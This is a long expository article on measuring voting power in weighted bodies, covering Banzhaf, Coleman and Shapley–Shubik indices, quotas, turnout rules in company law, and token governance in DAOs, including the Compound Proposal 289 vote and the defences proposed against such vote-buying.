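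The reciprocals of a member's power to block and power to pass add up to 2A/ψ + 2(1 − A)/ψ = 2/ψ, so the Banzhaf measure ψ is the harmonic mean of the two powers. A member with a Banzhaf measure of 1/8 might have powers of 1 and 1/15, or 1/8 for both.

Coleman's power to prevent and power to initiate both equal the Banzhaf measure if exactly half of all coalitions win, but a bare majority rule doesn't guarantee this. With weights of 50, 30, 10 and 10 and a quota of 51, a proposal fails if the votes split 50 to 50, so only 7 of the 16 coalitions win. A member with 10 votes has a power to prevent of 1/7 and a power to initiate of 1/9. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses Coleman's measures only for the presidential election, which had a quota of 60%, on the grounds that they equal the Banzhaf measure at a quota of 50%, which isn't always true.

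The difference becomes large at high quotas. Leech and Machover examined an EU Council of 27 members at quotas from 51% to 99%, resetting the weights each time so that every country kept the same share of power. Germany's Banzhaf index was 9.54% throughout. Dividing its swings by their counts of winning and losing coalitions gives the following figures:

| Quota | Germany's Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
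|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9.5% | 36% | 31% |
| 65% | 9.5% | 72% | 8% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 97% | 2% |

Germany's index is the same under these rules. At 75%, however, Germany could have blocked nearly any proposal that was about to pass but saved almost none that was about to fail.

The Banzhaf measure, ψ, is still useful because it shows what control of a member's vote is worth to an outsider, which Coleman's measures don't. Leech and Machover imagine an outsider who gains €1 million if a proposal passes and loses €1 million if it fails. Without any information about how the members will vote, this outsider should pay up to ψ million euros for control of a member's vote, and so should an opponent with the opposite stakes. At a quota of 10 in the four-member committee, the chance of passing is 15/16. A guaranteed yes from one member raises it to 1, and a guaranteed no lowers it to 7/8. Passing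 and failing differ by €2 million for each side, so control of the vote is worth €125,000 to either.

At that quota, a member's power to initiate is 1, but if each vote is a coin flip, only one proposal in 16 needs that member's vote to pass. The power matters much more to a member whose proposals nobody else supports, and such members are the most likely to care about a low quota.

### Why a low quota lifts small members

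At a quota of 10, the member with 50 votes has 40 more than it needs to win alone. Those extra votes never affect whether a coalition wins. In general, cutting every weight wᵢ above the quota q down to q doesn't change which coalitions win. A coalition with a member at or above the quota wins before and after the cut, and the weights in any other coalition stay the same.

Lowering the quota therefore brings the larger members' effective weights closer to those of the small ones. The table shows this for the four-member committee. Each row also applies to the nine quotas below the one listed, except the row for 51, which covers 51 to 60. The last two columns refer to a member with 10 votes.

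| Quota | Weights after cutting | Shapley–Shubik index | Swings (out of 8) | Winning coalitions (out of 16) | Power to initiate | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1/9 | 1/7 |
| 50 | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 1/7 | 1/9 |
| 40 | 40, 30, 10, 10 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 1/5 | 1/11 |
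| 30 | 30, 30, 10, 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20, 20, 10, 10 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 13 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 1 | 1/15 |

A 10-vote member's share of the remaining weight never falls as the quota drops. It is 10% at a quota of 51, 11% at 40, 12.5% at 30, 17% at 20 and 25% at 10. Its Shapley–Shubik index, however, is 1/12 at a quota of 51, zero at 30 and 1/12 again at 20. The index is zero at 30 because each of the two larger members can pass a proposal alone, while the two small members together are 10 votes short. The index exceeds 1/12 only at a quota of 10, where it is 1/4.

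Cutting the weights explains why small members end up with equal power once the quota is low enough, but it doesn't predict their power as the quota falls to that level. Even after the cut, weights can misrepresent power. Kurz (2018), in *Importance in systems with interval decisions*, gives the example of [7; 5, 4, 3, 1], which is the same rule as [2; 1, 1, 1, 0]. No weight exceeds the quota, so there is nothing to cut, yet the first three members have equal power and the fourth is a dummy. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) calls the quota's effect on a member with a fixed weight "highly erratic".

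The small member has one swing out of 8 at a quota of either 10 or 51, so its Banzhaf measure is 1/8 at both. Its share of the power is larger at 10 because the largest member drops from seven swings to one. Lowering the quota from 51 to 10 raises the small member's power to initiate from 1/9 to 1 but reduces its power to prevent from 1/7 to 1/15, so a small member that mainly wants to block proposals would be worse off.

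Zuckerman and colleagues point out that, whatever the weights, all members have equal power when the quota equals the smallest weight, since each can then pass a proposal alone. By the mirror rule, they also have equal power when each can block a proposal alone.

Large members have surplus weight at high quotas too. A member needs only W + 1 − q votes to block a proposal, and any votes beyond that add nothing. Removing them doesn't change which coalitions win, as long as the quota falls by the same total. At a quota of 91, ten votes are enough to block, so the largest member has 40 surplus votes and the next has 20. Removing these 60 votes gives [31; 10, 10, 10, 10], which again requires unanimity.

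### The quota that gives a member the most power

By the theorem of Zick and colleagues, a member with w votes has its highest Shapley–Shubik index at a quota of w. Few bodies would set a quota equal to the weight of one ordinary member, but by the mirror rule the member's index is just as high at a quota of W + 1 − w. Zick and colleagues note that this second quota is above half the total if the member has less than half the votes. A quota of w is the highest at which the member can pass a proposal alone, and W + 1 − w is the lowest at which it has a veto.

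The table is consistent with this. The 30-vote member's index peaks at 1/2 for quotas from 21 to 30 and from 71 to 80. These ranges include 30 and its mirror image, 71. The 10-vote members do best at 10 and 91, and the 50-vote member does best at 50 and 51. These members would disagree about the best quota even if they only wanted a larger share of the power.

Changing the quota by one vote can take a member's voting power from its highest level to its lowest. The index of the member with 23 of 439 votes is highest at a quota of 23 and lowest at 24. It peaks again at 417 and is equally low at 416, where the other members have exactly enough votes to pass a proposal without this one.

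Zick and colleagues prove that a quota of w + 1 is bad for any member in the lighter half of the body, provided the next member up is strictly heavier. Such a member has less than 1/n of the power, which is what it would have at a quota of 1. To see why, rank the members from lightest to heaviest and take the member of rank i. At a quota of w + 1, every heavier member can pass a proposal alone. Member i can be pivotal only if it joins before all n − i of them, which happens in 1/(n − i + 1) of the orders. It must not come first overall either, because it is one vote short by itself, and that rules out 1/n of the orders. This leaves

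φᵢ ≤ 1/(n − i + 1) − 1/n,

which is below 1/n when i is at most n/2.

In 100 simulated bodies of 30 members, with weights drawn from a Poisson distribution, Zick and colleagues found that each member's power was lowest at a quota of either 1 or w + 1. For the lightest 70–80% of members, w + 1 was usually the worse of the two. The pattern was less reliable when the weights were more spread out, and it fails in the four-member committee, where a 10-vote member has 1/12 of the power at a quota of 11 but none at 21.

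### Two groups that can both win

At a quota of 20, the member with 50 votes can adopt a policy alone. The two members with 10 votes each can then repeal it together, and the member with 50 votes can adopt it again. Kurz describes such situations as "very unpleasant and unstable" and notes that some researchers exclude rules that allow them.

A rule is *proper* if the members outside a winning coalition can never win as well. Any quota above half the total weight gives a proper rule, because two separate groups would need more than the total weight to both win. A quota at or below half also gives a proper rule unless the members can be divided into two groups that both reach the quota. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 and a quota of 30, no such division exists, because every winning coalition contains the largest member.

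The power to act gives a count of these divisions. The n members can divide into two opposing sides in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If the quota is at most half of W, the heavier side always wins, so the number of winning coalitions is 2ⁿ⁻¹ plus the number of divisions in which the lighter side wins too. The share of divisions with two winners is therefore

2A − 1.

In the four-member committee, the share of divisions that allow contradictory decisions is 1/8 at a quota of 50, where the only such division is the largest member against everyone else. The share rises to 3/8 at 40, 1/2 at 30, 5/8 at 20 and 7/8 at 10. The quota of 10 gives the small members equal power, but it also allows contradictory decisions in every division except the one with all four members on the same side.

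High quotas have the mirror-image problem of deadlock, where neither side can win. This happens in 7/8 of the divisions at a quota of 91 and in 1/8 of them at 51. A rule is *strong* if deadlock never happens.

A rule avoids both problems if exactly one side wins in every division, and *The topology of simple games* (2025) gives the standard result that these are the rules that equal their own duals. Kurz notes that a rule has this property if its weights are whole numbers with an odd total W and its quota is (W + 1)/2, which is its own mirror image. Coleman's two measures then both equal the Banzhaf measure. An even total works too if no coalition has exactly half the votes. In the parliament with 50, 50 and 20 seats, for example, quotas of 60 and 61 give the same rule. The four-member committee can split evenly, in which case both sides win with a quota of 50 and neither wins with a quota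 of 51.

The mirror rule compares votes on a single proposal, and the symmetry weakens when members can vote on the same matter again. At a quota of 91, any member can block a proposal however often the others bring it back. At a quota of 10, any member can pass a proposal, but any other member can then pass its repeal. The power to pass at a low quota is therefore less secure than the power to block at a high one, even though the indices are equal. The difference matters less when decisions don't conflict, such as when two groups each want to add an item to the agenda and both can be added.

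## Small groups under low thresholds and low turnout

Few organisations let 10% of the votes settle a question outright, since two rival groups could then keep reversing each other's decisions. Company law has many thresholds that low or lower, but most only let a few shareholders put a question to a vote of all shareholders.

### Starting a vote with 5%

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders with 5% of a UK company's voting capital can require the directors to call a general meeting. The directors have 21 days to call it and must hold it within 28 days of the notice. The Act's *Resolutions and meetings* part also lets holders of 5% of the votes put a resolution to a public company's annual meeting. Any 100 voting members can do the same if they have paid up an average of £100 each on their shares, or £10,000 in total, regardless of the company's size.

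The EU instead limits the minimum stake that a member state may require of shareholders who want to add an agenda item or table a draft resolution. Under *General Meetings of Shareholders*, a chapter of the EU's Shareholder Rights Directive, that minimum can't exceed 5% of the share capital.

American states differ more. In California, holders of 10% of the votes can call a special meeting, according to LegalFix's *Section 600*, a copy of the state's rule. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, only the board can call one unless the company's certificate or bylaws authorise someone else. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, in force since September 2025, lets listed companies opt into a rule that shareholders submitting a proposal must have held $1 million worth, or 3%, of the company's voting shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power.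 In a company worth $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of the shares, so soliciting is probably the harder condition to meet.

State rules may soon matter more. The federal Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who meet an ownership threshold put proposals on a company's annual ballot. On 28 August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent for review a proposal to rescind the rule, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states*.

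The US Supreme Court has an unweighted version of the same arrangement. As Waldron (2014) points out in *Five to Four*, the Court hears a case if four of the nine justices want to, under its "rule of four", but needs a majority, often a bare one, to decide it. If every justice voted by coin flip, each would have a 43% power to initiate a hearing and a 15% power to prevent one. Both figures would be 27% if a hearing took five votes.

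In *Submajority Rules*, Vermeule (2005) defines submajority rules as those that give a voting minority the power to change the status quo. One of his examples is the rule that lets a fifth of the legislators present in either house of Congress force a roll-call vote. This makes the majority go on record, though it doesn't let the minority win the vote.

These thresholds don't produce contradictory outcomes, because starting one vote doesn't prevent another. If the justices split five to four over which of two cases to hear, the Court can hear both. A shareholders' meeting can also vote on two rival resolutions. The outcomes would conflict only if opposing groups each passed one, which a majority requirement prevents.

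A low threshold for proposing a resolution gives small shareholders no extra swings when the proposal and the vote are considered together. If a resolution needs 5% of the shares to reach the meeting and a majority to pass, any majority can supply the 5%, so the same groups can pass it as under majority rule alone. But the threshold does remove the board's veto over the agenda. If only the board can call a special meeting, even holders of 60% of the shares can't get one without its consent.

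The case for low thresholds is fairly strong where a majority still has to agree. In a 2026 petition quoted by ESG Dive, investors called shareholder proposals one of the few ways for dispersed owners to hold management to account. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* adds that a proposal costs far less than a campaign to replace the board. Most American proposals are also advisory, according to the National Law Review, so the company doesn't have to act on one that passes.

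The main argument on the other side, made by the Texas bill's sponsor in a statement published by the Texas Legislature, is that the bill would save companies money and let them focus on issues that matter to the majority. That is a reason to filter out proposals that hardly anyone supports, but it has little to do with small groups taking control. Small groups can take control only if the second stage is also easy to pass, which depends on how many people vote.

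### How turnout lowers the real quota

A "majority" usually means a majority of the votes cast. For a vote by shares at a UK company meeting, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a simple majority of the votes cast to pass an ordinary resolution and 75% to pass a special resolution. With 40% turnout, shareholders with just over 20% of all votes can pass an ordinary resolution, and those with 30% can pass a special one. Shareholders with just over 10% can block a special resolution.

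A private company can avoid this by using a written resolution. Under the Act, the required majority is then a share of all eligible members' votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

Suppose members holding a share t of all the weight vote. A proposal passes if it gets more than half of the votes cast and the yes votes also make up at least a share Q of all the weight. Call Q the *yes minimum*. A bloc that wants to be certain of winning, even if everyone else who votes opposes it, needs about

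max(t/2, Q).

It needs slightly more than t/2 when that is the larger number, because a tie fails. With a yes minimum of 4%, the formula gives:

| Turnout (t) | Bloc certain of winning, as a share of all weight | As a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 40% | just over 20% | just over 50% |
| 10% | just over 5% | just over 50% |
| 6% | 4% | 67% |
| 5% | 4% | 80% |
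| below 4% | none | none |

At 10% turnout, a member who casts 6% of all the weight is a dictator among those who vote, and the other voters are dummies. The others together cast only 4%, so they can neither block this member's proposals nor pass their own against its vote. The yes minimum doesn't prevent this because the member's weight alone exceeds it.

The minimum starts to matter when turnout falls below 2Q, or 8% in this example. It then works like a supermajority rule among those who vote. At 5% turnout, opponents with just over 1% of the total weight can block a proposal, and below 4% nothing can pass.

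The formula takes turnout as given, but a controversial proposal may draw people who don't normally vote. The member with 6% would lose by 7% to 6% if opponents with another 3% voted. It is therefore safer to compare a bloc with the opponents who might vote than with those who usually do.

Low turnout also brings back some of the instability of low quotas. A group with 6% of the weight can win a vote in March when a group with 7% doesn't vote, and the larger group can reverse the decision in June. If a decision required more than half of all the weight, as a written resolution does, opponents could reverse it only by winning over some of the original supporters.

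### Defeating a proposal by staying away

Many organisations require a minimum turnout instead of a minimum of yes votes. The usual word for this is *quorum*, although token-governed organisations often use it to mean a minimum of yes votes. The difference matters because, under a turnout minimum, opponents can block a proposal by not voting.

With a participation minimum of 10%, a proposal whose supporters hold 7% of the voting weight passes only if the no votes are at least 3% and less than 7%. If opponents with 5% vote against it, turnout is 12% and the proposal passes by 7% to 5%. If they stay away, turnout is only 7% and it fails. If the opponents hold only 2%, the proposal fails even if they vote, since turnout reaches only 9%. Opponents with 8% can outvote the supporters.

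With a participation minimum, an extra no vote can help a proposal pass, which never happens in ordinary weighted voting. Opponents therefore have to guess how many others will vote before deciding whether to vote themselves. A 4% minimum for yes votes avoids this problem, because the supporters' 7% is enough whether or not the opponents vote, provided the opponents don't outvote them.

It also matters whom the minimum counts. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes a minimum number of members present from a minimum number who don't abstain. If presence is enough, opponents who attend and abstain help make the vote valid, so those who want to prevent a valid vote have to leave or stay away.

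Delaware law by default requires holders of a majority of the shares to be present or represented, but a company can lower this to one third. A proposal then needs a majority of the shares present, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. With one third of the shares present, just over one sixth of all shares can pass a proposal.

California combines a participation minimum with a yes minimum. According to Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 602*, the yes votes must be a majority of the shares voting and also a majority of the required quorum. With the default quorum of half the shares, the second condition requires yes votes from just over 25% of all shares. Suppose 60% of the shares are represented, with 26% voting yes, 10% voting no and 24% abstaining. The proposal passes under California's default rule but fails under Delaware's, which would require yes votes from more than 30%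 of all shares. If only 20% vote yes and 30% abstain, it fails in both states.

Both states also have a remedy for a boycott. If a Delaware company hasn't held its annual meeting within 30 days of the set date, or within 13 months if no date was set, any stockholder can ask a court to order one. The shares represented at that meeting then count as a quorum, whatever the company's own rules require. California has a similar rule for court-ordered meetings. The drawback is that a very small group may end up deciding the vote.

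Participation minimums have a better justification than tradition. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) models the decision to act on a vote as a guess about what non-voters want. A given lead is weak evidence of their views when few people vote, but may be conclusive when turnout is high. The best rule in the model bases the required lead on turnout and the time left to vote, and it includes a quorum even though the model doesn't assume one. However, voters may not resemble non-voters, and a group that has bought votes to win one decision certainly doesn't.

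### Turnout in token-governed organisations

Votes are easiest to buy in *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs). Their members hold tokens recorded on a blockchain, normally with one vote per token, and often use them to govern financial software and its treasury. Anyone can buy the tokens on the open market, and in many DAOs a successful proposal takes effect automatically.

Turnout in DAOs is very low. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied 54 DAOs and averaged turnout over up to 20 recent proposals in each. Across the DAOs, the median was 4.3% of all tokens and the mean was 9.4%. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) gives a similar typical figure of about 5% of the tokens in circulation. At a turnout of 4.3%, about 2.2% of all tokens is enough for a majority, unless the rules require a higher minimum of yes votes.

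One reason for low turnout is that many tokens can't vote until their holders register them. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the eligible tokens were registered in 32 of the 36 organisations that required registration. Registration is meant to keep the organisation's own treasury from voting, but it also excludes ordinary holders who don't register.

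Holders can also delegate their votes to a representative. In the median organisation studied by Madhwal and colleagues, the largest delegate had 42% of all delegated votes and the ten largest had 98%. In 24 of the 38 organisations where the researchers could work out how many delegates it took to meet the quorum, the largest delegate was enough. That delegate might still fail to pass a proposal if others voted against it. If one person controls several delegates' accounts, these figures understate how concentrated power is.

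In another 11 organisations, the quorum was higher than the total of all delegated votes, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated. A high fixed minimum that protects against small groups can therefore also block every proposal.

The Cardano blockchain avoids such deadlock by letting the quota fall with participation. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes a threshold of 67% of active tokens, meaning those delegated to registered representatives who don't abstain. In March 2026, about 15.7% of all tokens were active, so approval required about 10.5% of all tokens. If half of all tokens had to take part, nothing could pass. The document acknowledges the risk that, if only 10% were active, a coalition with about 7% of all tokens could pass anything subject to the 67% threshold. The hope is that this risk will push passive holders to delegate.

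### Compound's Proposal 289

In July 2024 a group with less than 7% of the tokens won control of about $24 million in a vote at Compound, a lending service governed by holders of its COMP token. Proposal 289 moved 499,000 COMP to a vault run by a group called the Golden Boys, whose leader went by Humpy. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, as reported in The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, only 57 addresses voted.

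There are 10 million COMP tokens in total, so the yes votes were 6.8% of the supply, the no votes were 6.3%, and turnout was 13.2%. Figures in the Web3 Telegraph's *Compound Governance Showdown* imply a minimum of 400,000 votes, or 4% of the supply. The formula above then gives max(6.6%, 4%), so the minimum made no difference to the result, and a bloc needed just over 6.6% to be certain of winning at that turnout.

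Turnout was about three times the median that Madhwal and colleagues found, so some people were paying attention, but the opponents had little warning. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced the tokens to 29 addresses that had acquired them over the previous four months, mostly through exchanges. The group had also borrowed 118,089 COMP through Compound. People on Compound's forum thought the group had about 325,000 votes, fewer than the minimum, when it had more than 680,000.

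The group's two earlier proposals had failed, and the number of votes against fell with each attempt. On the third attempt, 563,591 of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had only about 118,600 yes votes, far short of the minimum, so opponents had little reason to think they needed more votes. About 19% of all COMP was registered to vote in September 2025. If the figure was similar in July 2024, some 600,000 registered votes went unused, about twelve times the margin.

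The COMP price fell by 6.7%, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024). Humpy denied that the group was misusing the money and pointed to limits on what it could do with the funds. By 30 July, Humpy and Compound had reached a truce. Compound's token holders later voted to let a separate party veto proposals.

The group won a majority under the published rules, though critics called the vote an attack. Its opponents were also a small group, with only 6.3% of the tokens. A bloc of the same size could have passed a useful proposal in the same way. The case is worrying because the group bought or borrowed most of its votes for this vote and hid their number until it was nearly too late to respond.

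### Attempts to protect against small groups

Raising Compound's minimum for yes votes would have stopped Proposal 289 only if the new minimum had been above 6.8% of all tokens, and a minimum that high would block every proposal in an organisation with typical turnout. Changing the timing rules for votes looks more promising. Pahari and colleagues report that Angle, Origin and Frax extend a vote by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum late, as Proposal 289 did. On the last day of a vote, Lido accepts only votes against the proposal. The other 44 of the 48 organisations in the study had no protection against last-minute voting.

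Aave requires a lead of 80,000 votes, which is 0.5% of its tokens. The same percentage at Compound would have been 50,000 votes. Proposal 289 won by 48,555, so that requirement would have narrowly stopped it, although the group behind it could easily have bought another 1,500 tokens if it had known the rule.

A holding period would have been harder to get around. Texas applies its six-month requirement only to shareholders who make proposals, but a similar rule for voting would have excluded tokens bought in the previous four months. It would also exclude honest newcomers and work rather badly in a market where tokens change hands constantly.

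Some organisations try to weaken large holders by giving them less than one vote per token. *Concave is the New Linear* shows why this fails when one person can open many accounts. Under a square-root rule, for example, 10,000 tokens in one account give 100 votes. The same tokens give 1,000 votes when spread evenly over 100 accounts, and 10,000 votes when each account holds one token. A large holder can escape the limit by splitting tokens this way, and a small holder who doesn't split gains nothing.

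Encouraging delegation raises the number of votes cast but may give a few delegates control of most of them. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that current systems often make inequality worse and proposes matching holders with delegates who share their interests. Matching might make the large delegates more representative, but it would not by itself stop someone from buying enough tokens to win a vote.

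A veto has the best record of stopping purchased majorities. Pahari and colleagues count five failures among ten attempts to take over an organisation by acquiring tokens. In each failure, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But a veto works only if its holder notices the threat. Yuan Finance had a veto holder who did nothing, and the attack succeeded. A delay between the vote and its execution also helps by giving someone time to cancel the proposal, but it is of little use if nobody has the power to cancel.

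The veto holder can also block proposals that most token holders want. At Venus, another lending service, a majority of the votes cast supported handing over control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled the proposal. The cancellation probably saved the treasury, but it also meant that one party could, without holding any tokens, overrule everyone who had voted.

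## One or two large stakeholders among many small ones

A listed company often has one or two large shareholders and thousands of small ones. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives such a company as a typical case for models that treat the small holders as an "ocean" of votes. In the simplest version, one holder has a share w < 1/2 of the votes, and small holders split the remaining 1 − w into ever smaller shares. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are often close in a committee, but here they can differ greatly and respond differently to the quota.

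### One large holder by the Shapley–Shubik index

Shapiro and Shapley proved in *Values of Large Games, I* (1978) that the large holders' indices approach a limit as the small holdings shrink towards zero. In *Values of Large Games II* (1978), Milnor and Shapley developed the theory for games that have a continuum of small holders from the start. With one large holder, the limit takes a few lines to derive.

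Let every shareholder arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which produces the same random orders as before. If the crowd is large, almost exactly a share t of its votes has arrived by time t, and these amount to t(1 − w). The large holder, arriving at time t, is pivotal if

t(1 − w) < q ≤ t(1 − w) + w.

So the holder must arrive between (q − w)/(1 − w) and q/(1 − w). All arrival times are equally likely, which means that the index is the length of this window, leaving out any part below 0 or above 1:

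| Quota | Shapley–Shubik index of the large holder |
|---|---|
| up to w | q/(1 − w) |
| from w to 1 − w | w/(1 − w) |
| above 1 − w | (1 − q)/(1 − w) |

A holder with 20% of the votes has 25% of the power at every quota from 20% to 80%. Raising the quota within this range moves the window later but doesn't change its length. At a quota of 10% or 90%, half of the window falls outside the possible arrival times, so the index is 12.5%. The average over all quotas is still 20%, as the averaging rule requires.

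The index equals the holder's 20% share of the votes when the quota is exactly 16% or 84%. Choosing 84% for this reason would also give the holder a veto, since all the other voters together have only 80%.

### One large holder by the Banzhaf measure

Dubey and Shapley studied the same situation in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) and found striking differences. If thousands of small holders vote by coin flip, their votes split almost evenly, so the crowd contributes about (1 − w)/2 to the yes side. The large holder then has a swing if

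(1 − w)/2 < q ≤ (1 + w)/2,

or in other words if the quota is within w/2 of one half. For a 20% holder, this means a quota between 40% and 60%. Inside that range the crowd supplies about 40% and the holder's vote decides nearly every proposal. At lower quotas the crowd's 40% is enough without the holder, and at higher ones it isn't enough even with the holder.

To see how sharp the change is in a finite company, suppose one shareholder has 200 of the 1,000 votes and 800 others have one each. The figures below are for the large shareholder.

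| Quota (votes) | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 550 | 25% | 100% | 98% |
| 600 | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| 650 | 25% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 700 | 25% | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 840 | 20% | practically 0 | 0.2% |

At a quota of 700, the large shareholder has 200 times as many votes as a small one but is only about four times as likely to have a swing. de Raaij and colleagues point out that this kind of ratio approaches a constant as the number of small shareholders grows. Together, the small shareholders therefore hold nearly all of the Banzhaf index because there are so many of them, even though each has almost no chance of affecting the outcome.

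At a quota of 650, the large shareholder's Banzhaf index is below 1%, but the company still could not ignore this shareholder. A proposal needs 450 votes from the small shareholders if the large one supports it, and 650 otherwise. If the small shareholders vote by coin flip, they rarely cast 450 votes in favor and almost never 650. Hardly any proposals pass, and the large shareholder could have stopped nearly every one that does, so Coleman's power to prevent is close to 1.

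The smaller the small holdings are, the sharper the edges of the range. If each small holder has a share a of all the votes, the standard deviation of the crowd's yes vote is ½√((1 − w)a). In the 1,000-vote company this is 1.4 percentage points, so a quota of 550 is safely inside the range and 650 is safely outside it.

Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, compared the limits with indices calculated for Conder Group, whose largest shareholder had a 35% stake, assuming only 78 shareholders in total. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index was 92%, compared with 99% in the limit. The Shapley–Shubik index was about 51% in both cases, so it approaches its limit with far fewer shareholders.

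### Why the two indices disagree

The disagreement is easier to understand using Straffin's assumption that all voters share the same probability p of voting yes. If the small stakeholders hold 80% of the votes, their yes votes make up about 80% × p of the total. At a quota of 50%, the 20% holder decides the outcome if those yes votes make up between 30% and 50% of the total, which happens when p is between about 37.5% and 62.5%.

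These values of p make up a quarter of the possible range, so the holder's Shapley–Shubik index is 25%. The Banzhaf measure uses only p = 50%, where the holder always decides the outcome.

Changing the quota moves the range of popularity in which the holder decides:

| Quota | Support within the crowd at which a 20% holder decides |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 65% | 56.25% to 81.25% |
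| 80% | 75% to 100% |

Each range is 25 percentage points long, so the Shapley–Shubik index stays the same. The Banzhaf measure drops from about 1 to about 0 once the range no longer includes 50%. (If small holders were expected to vote yes with some other fixed probability, it would drop at different quotas.)

Neither assumption about p is very realistic for a company. Thousands of small shareholders who read the same news won't split evenly on every proposal, but proposals with 5% support probably don't reach a vote as often as those with 50%. If most proposals are controversial but not evenly balanced, the large holder's chance of a swing at a simple majority will be between the two figures.

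### Two large holders

A second large holder can reduce the first one's power drastically by the Banzhaf index and only slightly by the Shapley–Shubik index.

Suppose two large holders have 30% and 20% of the votes, and many small holders share the other 50% and each vote by flipping a coin. The small holders together supply about 25% in favor, so the large holders must supply the rest of the quota q. Dubey and Shapley's result lets us ignore the small holders and treat the two large ones as a committee with a quota of q − 25%.

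- For quotas between 25% and 45%, either holder can pass a proposal alone, so they have equal power.
- Between 45% and 55%, the 30% holder can pass a proposal alone and the 20% holder can't. The larger holder has practically all the power.
- Between 55% and 75%, a proposal needs both, and they are equal again.
- Below 25% or above 75%, the crowd has nearly all of the Banzhaf index, though again nobody has much chance of a swing.

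For the Shapley–Shubik index, write α for the crowd's share and w₁ and w₂ for the two holders' shares. If the first holder arrives at time t and the second hasn't arrived yet, which has probability 1 − t, the first is pivotal for t between (q − w₁)/α and q/α. If the second has arrived, which has probability t, the window is the same length but starts earlier by w₂/α. Adding the probabilities at matching points of the two windows gives

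(1 − t) + (t − w₂/α) = 1 − w₂/α.

The arrival time cancels, and with it the quota. Multiplying by the length of the window gives the first holder's index:

φ₁ = (w₁/α)(1 − w₂/α).

This holds as long as both windows lie between 0 and 1, so the quota must be at least w₁ + w₂ and at most α. In this range, a holder with 20% of the votes has an index of 25% if everyone else is small, and 22% if another holder also has 20%.

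Holders with 30% and 20% have half the votes between them, so the formula applies only at a quota of exactly 50%. At other quotas some of the windows are cut off, and the indices do change:

| Quota | Banzhaf index: 30% holder, 20% holder | Shapley–Shubik index: 30% holder, 20% holder, crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100%, 0% | 36%, 16%, 48% |
| 60% | 50%, 50% | 38%, 18%, 44% |
| 70% | 50%, 50% | 44%, 24%, 32% |
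| 80% | 0%, 0% | 32%, 32%, 36% |
| 90% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 18%, 64% |

Results for quotas below 50% mirror those for quotas above 50%. Raising the quota from 50% to 60% halves the larger holder's power by the Banzhaf index but slightly increases it by the Shapley–Shubik index.

### Quotas on the boundary

In this example, as the number of small holders grows, both large holders' Banzhaf indices fall to zero at quotas of exactly 25%, 45%, 55% and 75%. This happens even at 45% and 55%, although the two large holders share all the power at quotas just below and just above each of these. Dubey and Shapley called these four quotas *pitfall points*.

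At a pitfall point, the outcome depends on whether slightly more or slightly less than half of the small holders vote yes. With n small holders, each one's chance of a swing is proportional to 1/√n, so their combined total is proportional to √n and grows without limit. Each large holder's chance can't exceed 1, so dividing each chance by the total makes the large holders look negligible when n is large.

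The 600-vote quota in the 1,000-vote company is such a point. The large shareholder still has a swing in about half of all cases, but the 800 small shareholders together average 22 times as many swings, so the large shareholder's index is 4%.

*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) used pitfall points to argue against the Banzhaf index. In its example, three large holders have 40%, 30% and 20% of the votes, a crowd has 10%, and the quota is 55%. The crowd supplies about 5%, and the 30% and 20% holders reach the quota exactly if half the crowd joins them. All three large holders have a limiting index of zero. If the largest gives a small part of its votes to the crowd, any two of the three can pass a proposal and each has an index of 1/3, so the largest holder appears to gain by giving votes away.

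The paradoxical gain comes from dividing by the crowd's total, and it disappears in the Banzhaf measure. In Weber's example, the largest holder's chance of a swing falls from 5/8 to 1/2 when it gives up the votes, so it loses influence. Weber also proved that a large holder's measure at a pitfall point is the average of its values just above and just below that point.

Weber's deeper objection is that the assumptions behind the Banzhaf index are inconsistent. The index calculates each member's power as if that member arrived exactly halfway through the arrival period and everyone else arrived at random times, which can't be true for every member at once. This is a good reason not to read the Banzhaf index as shares of a fixed total, but it doesn't affect the Banzhaf measure.

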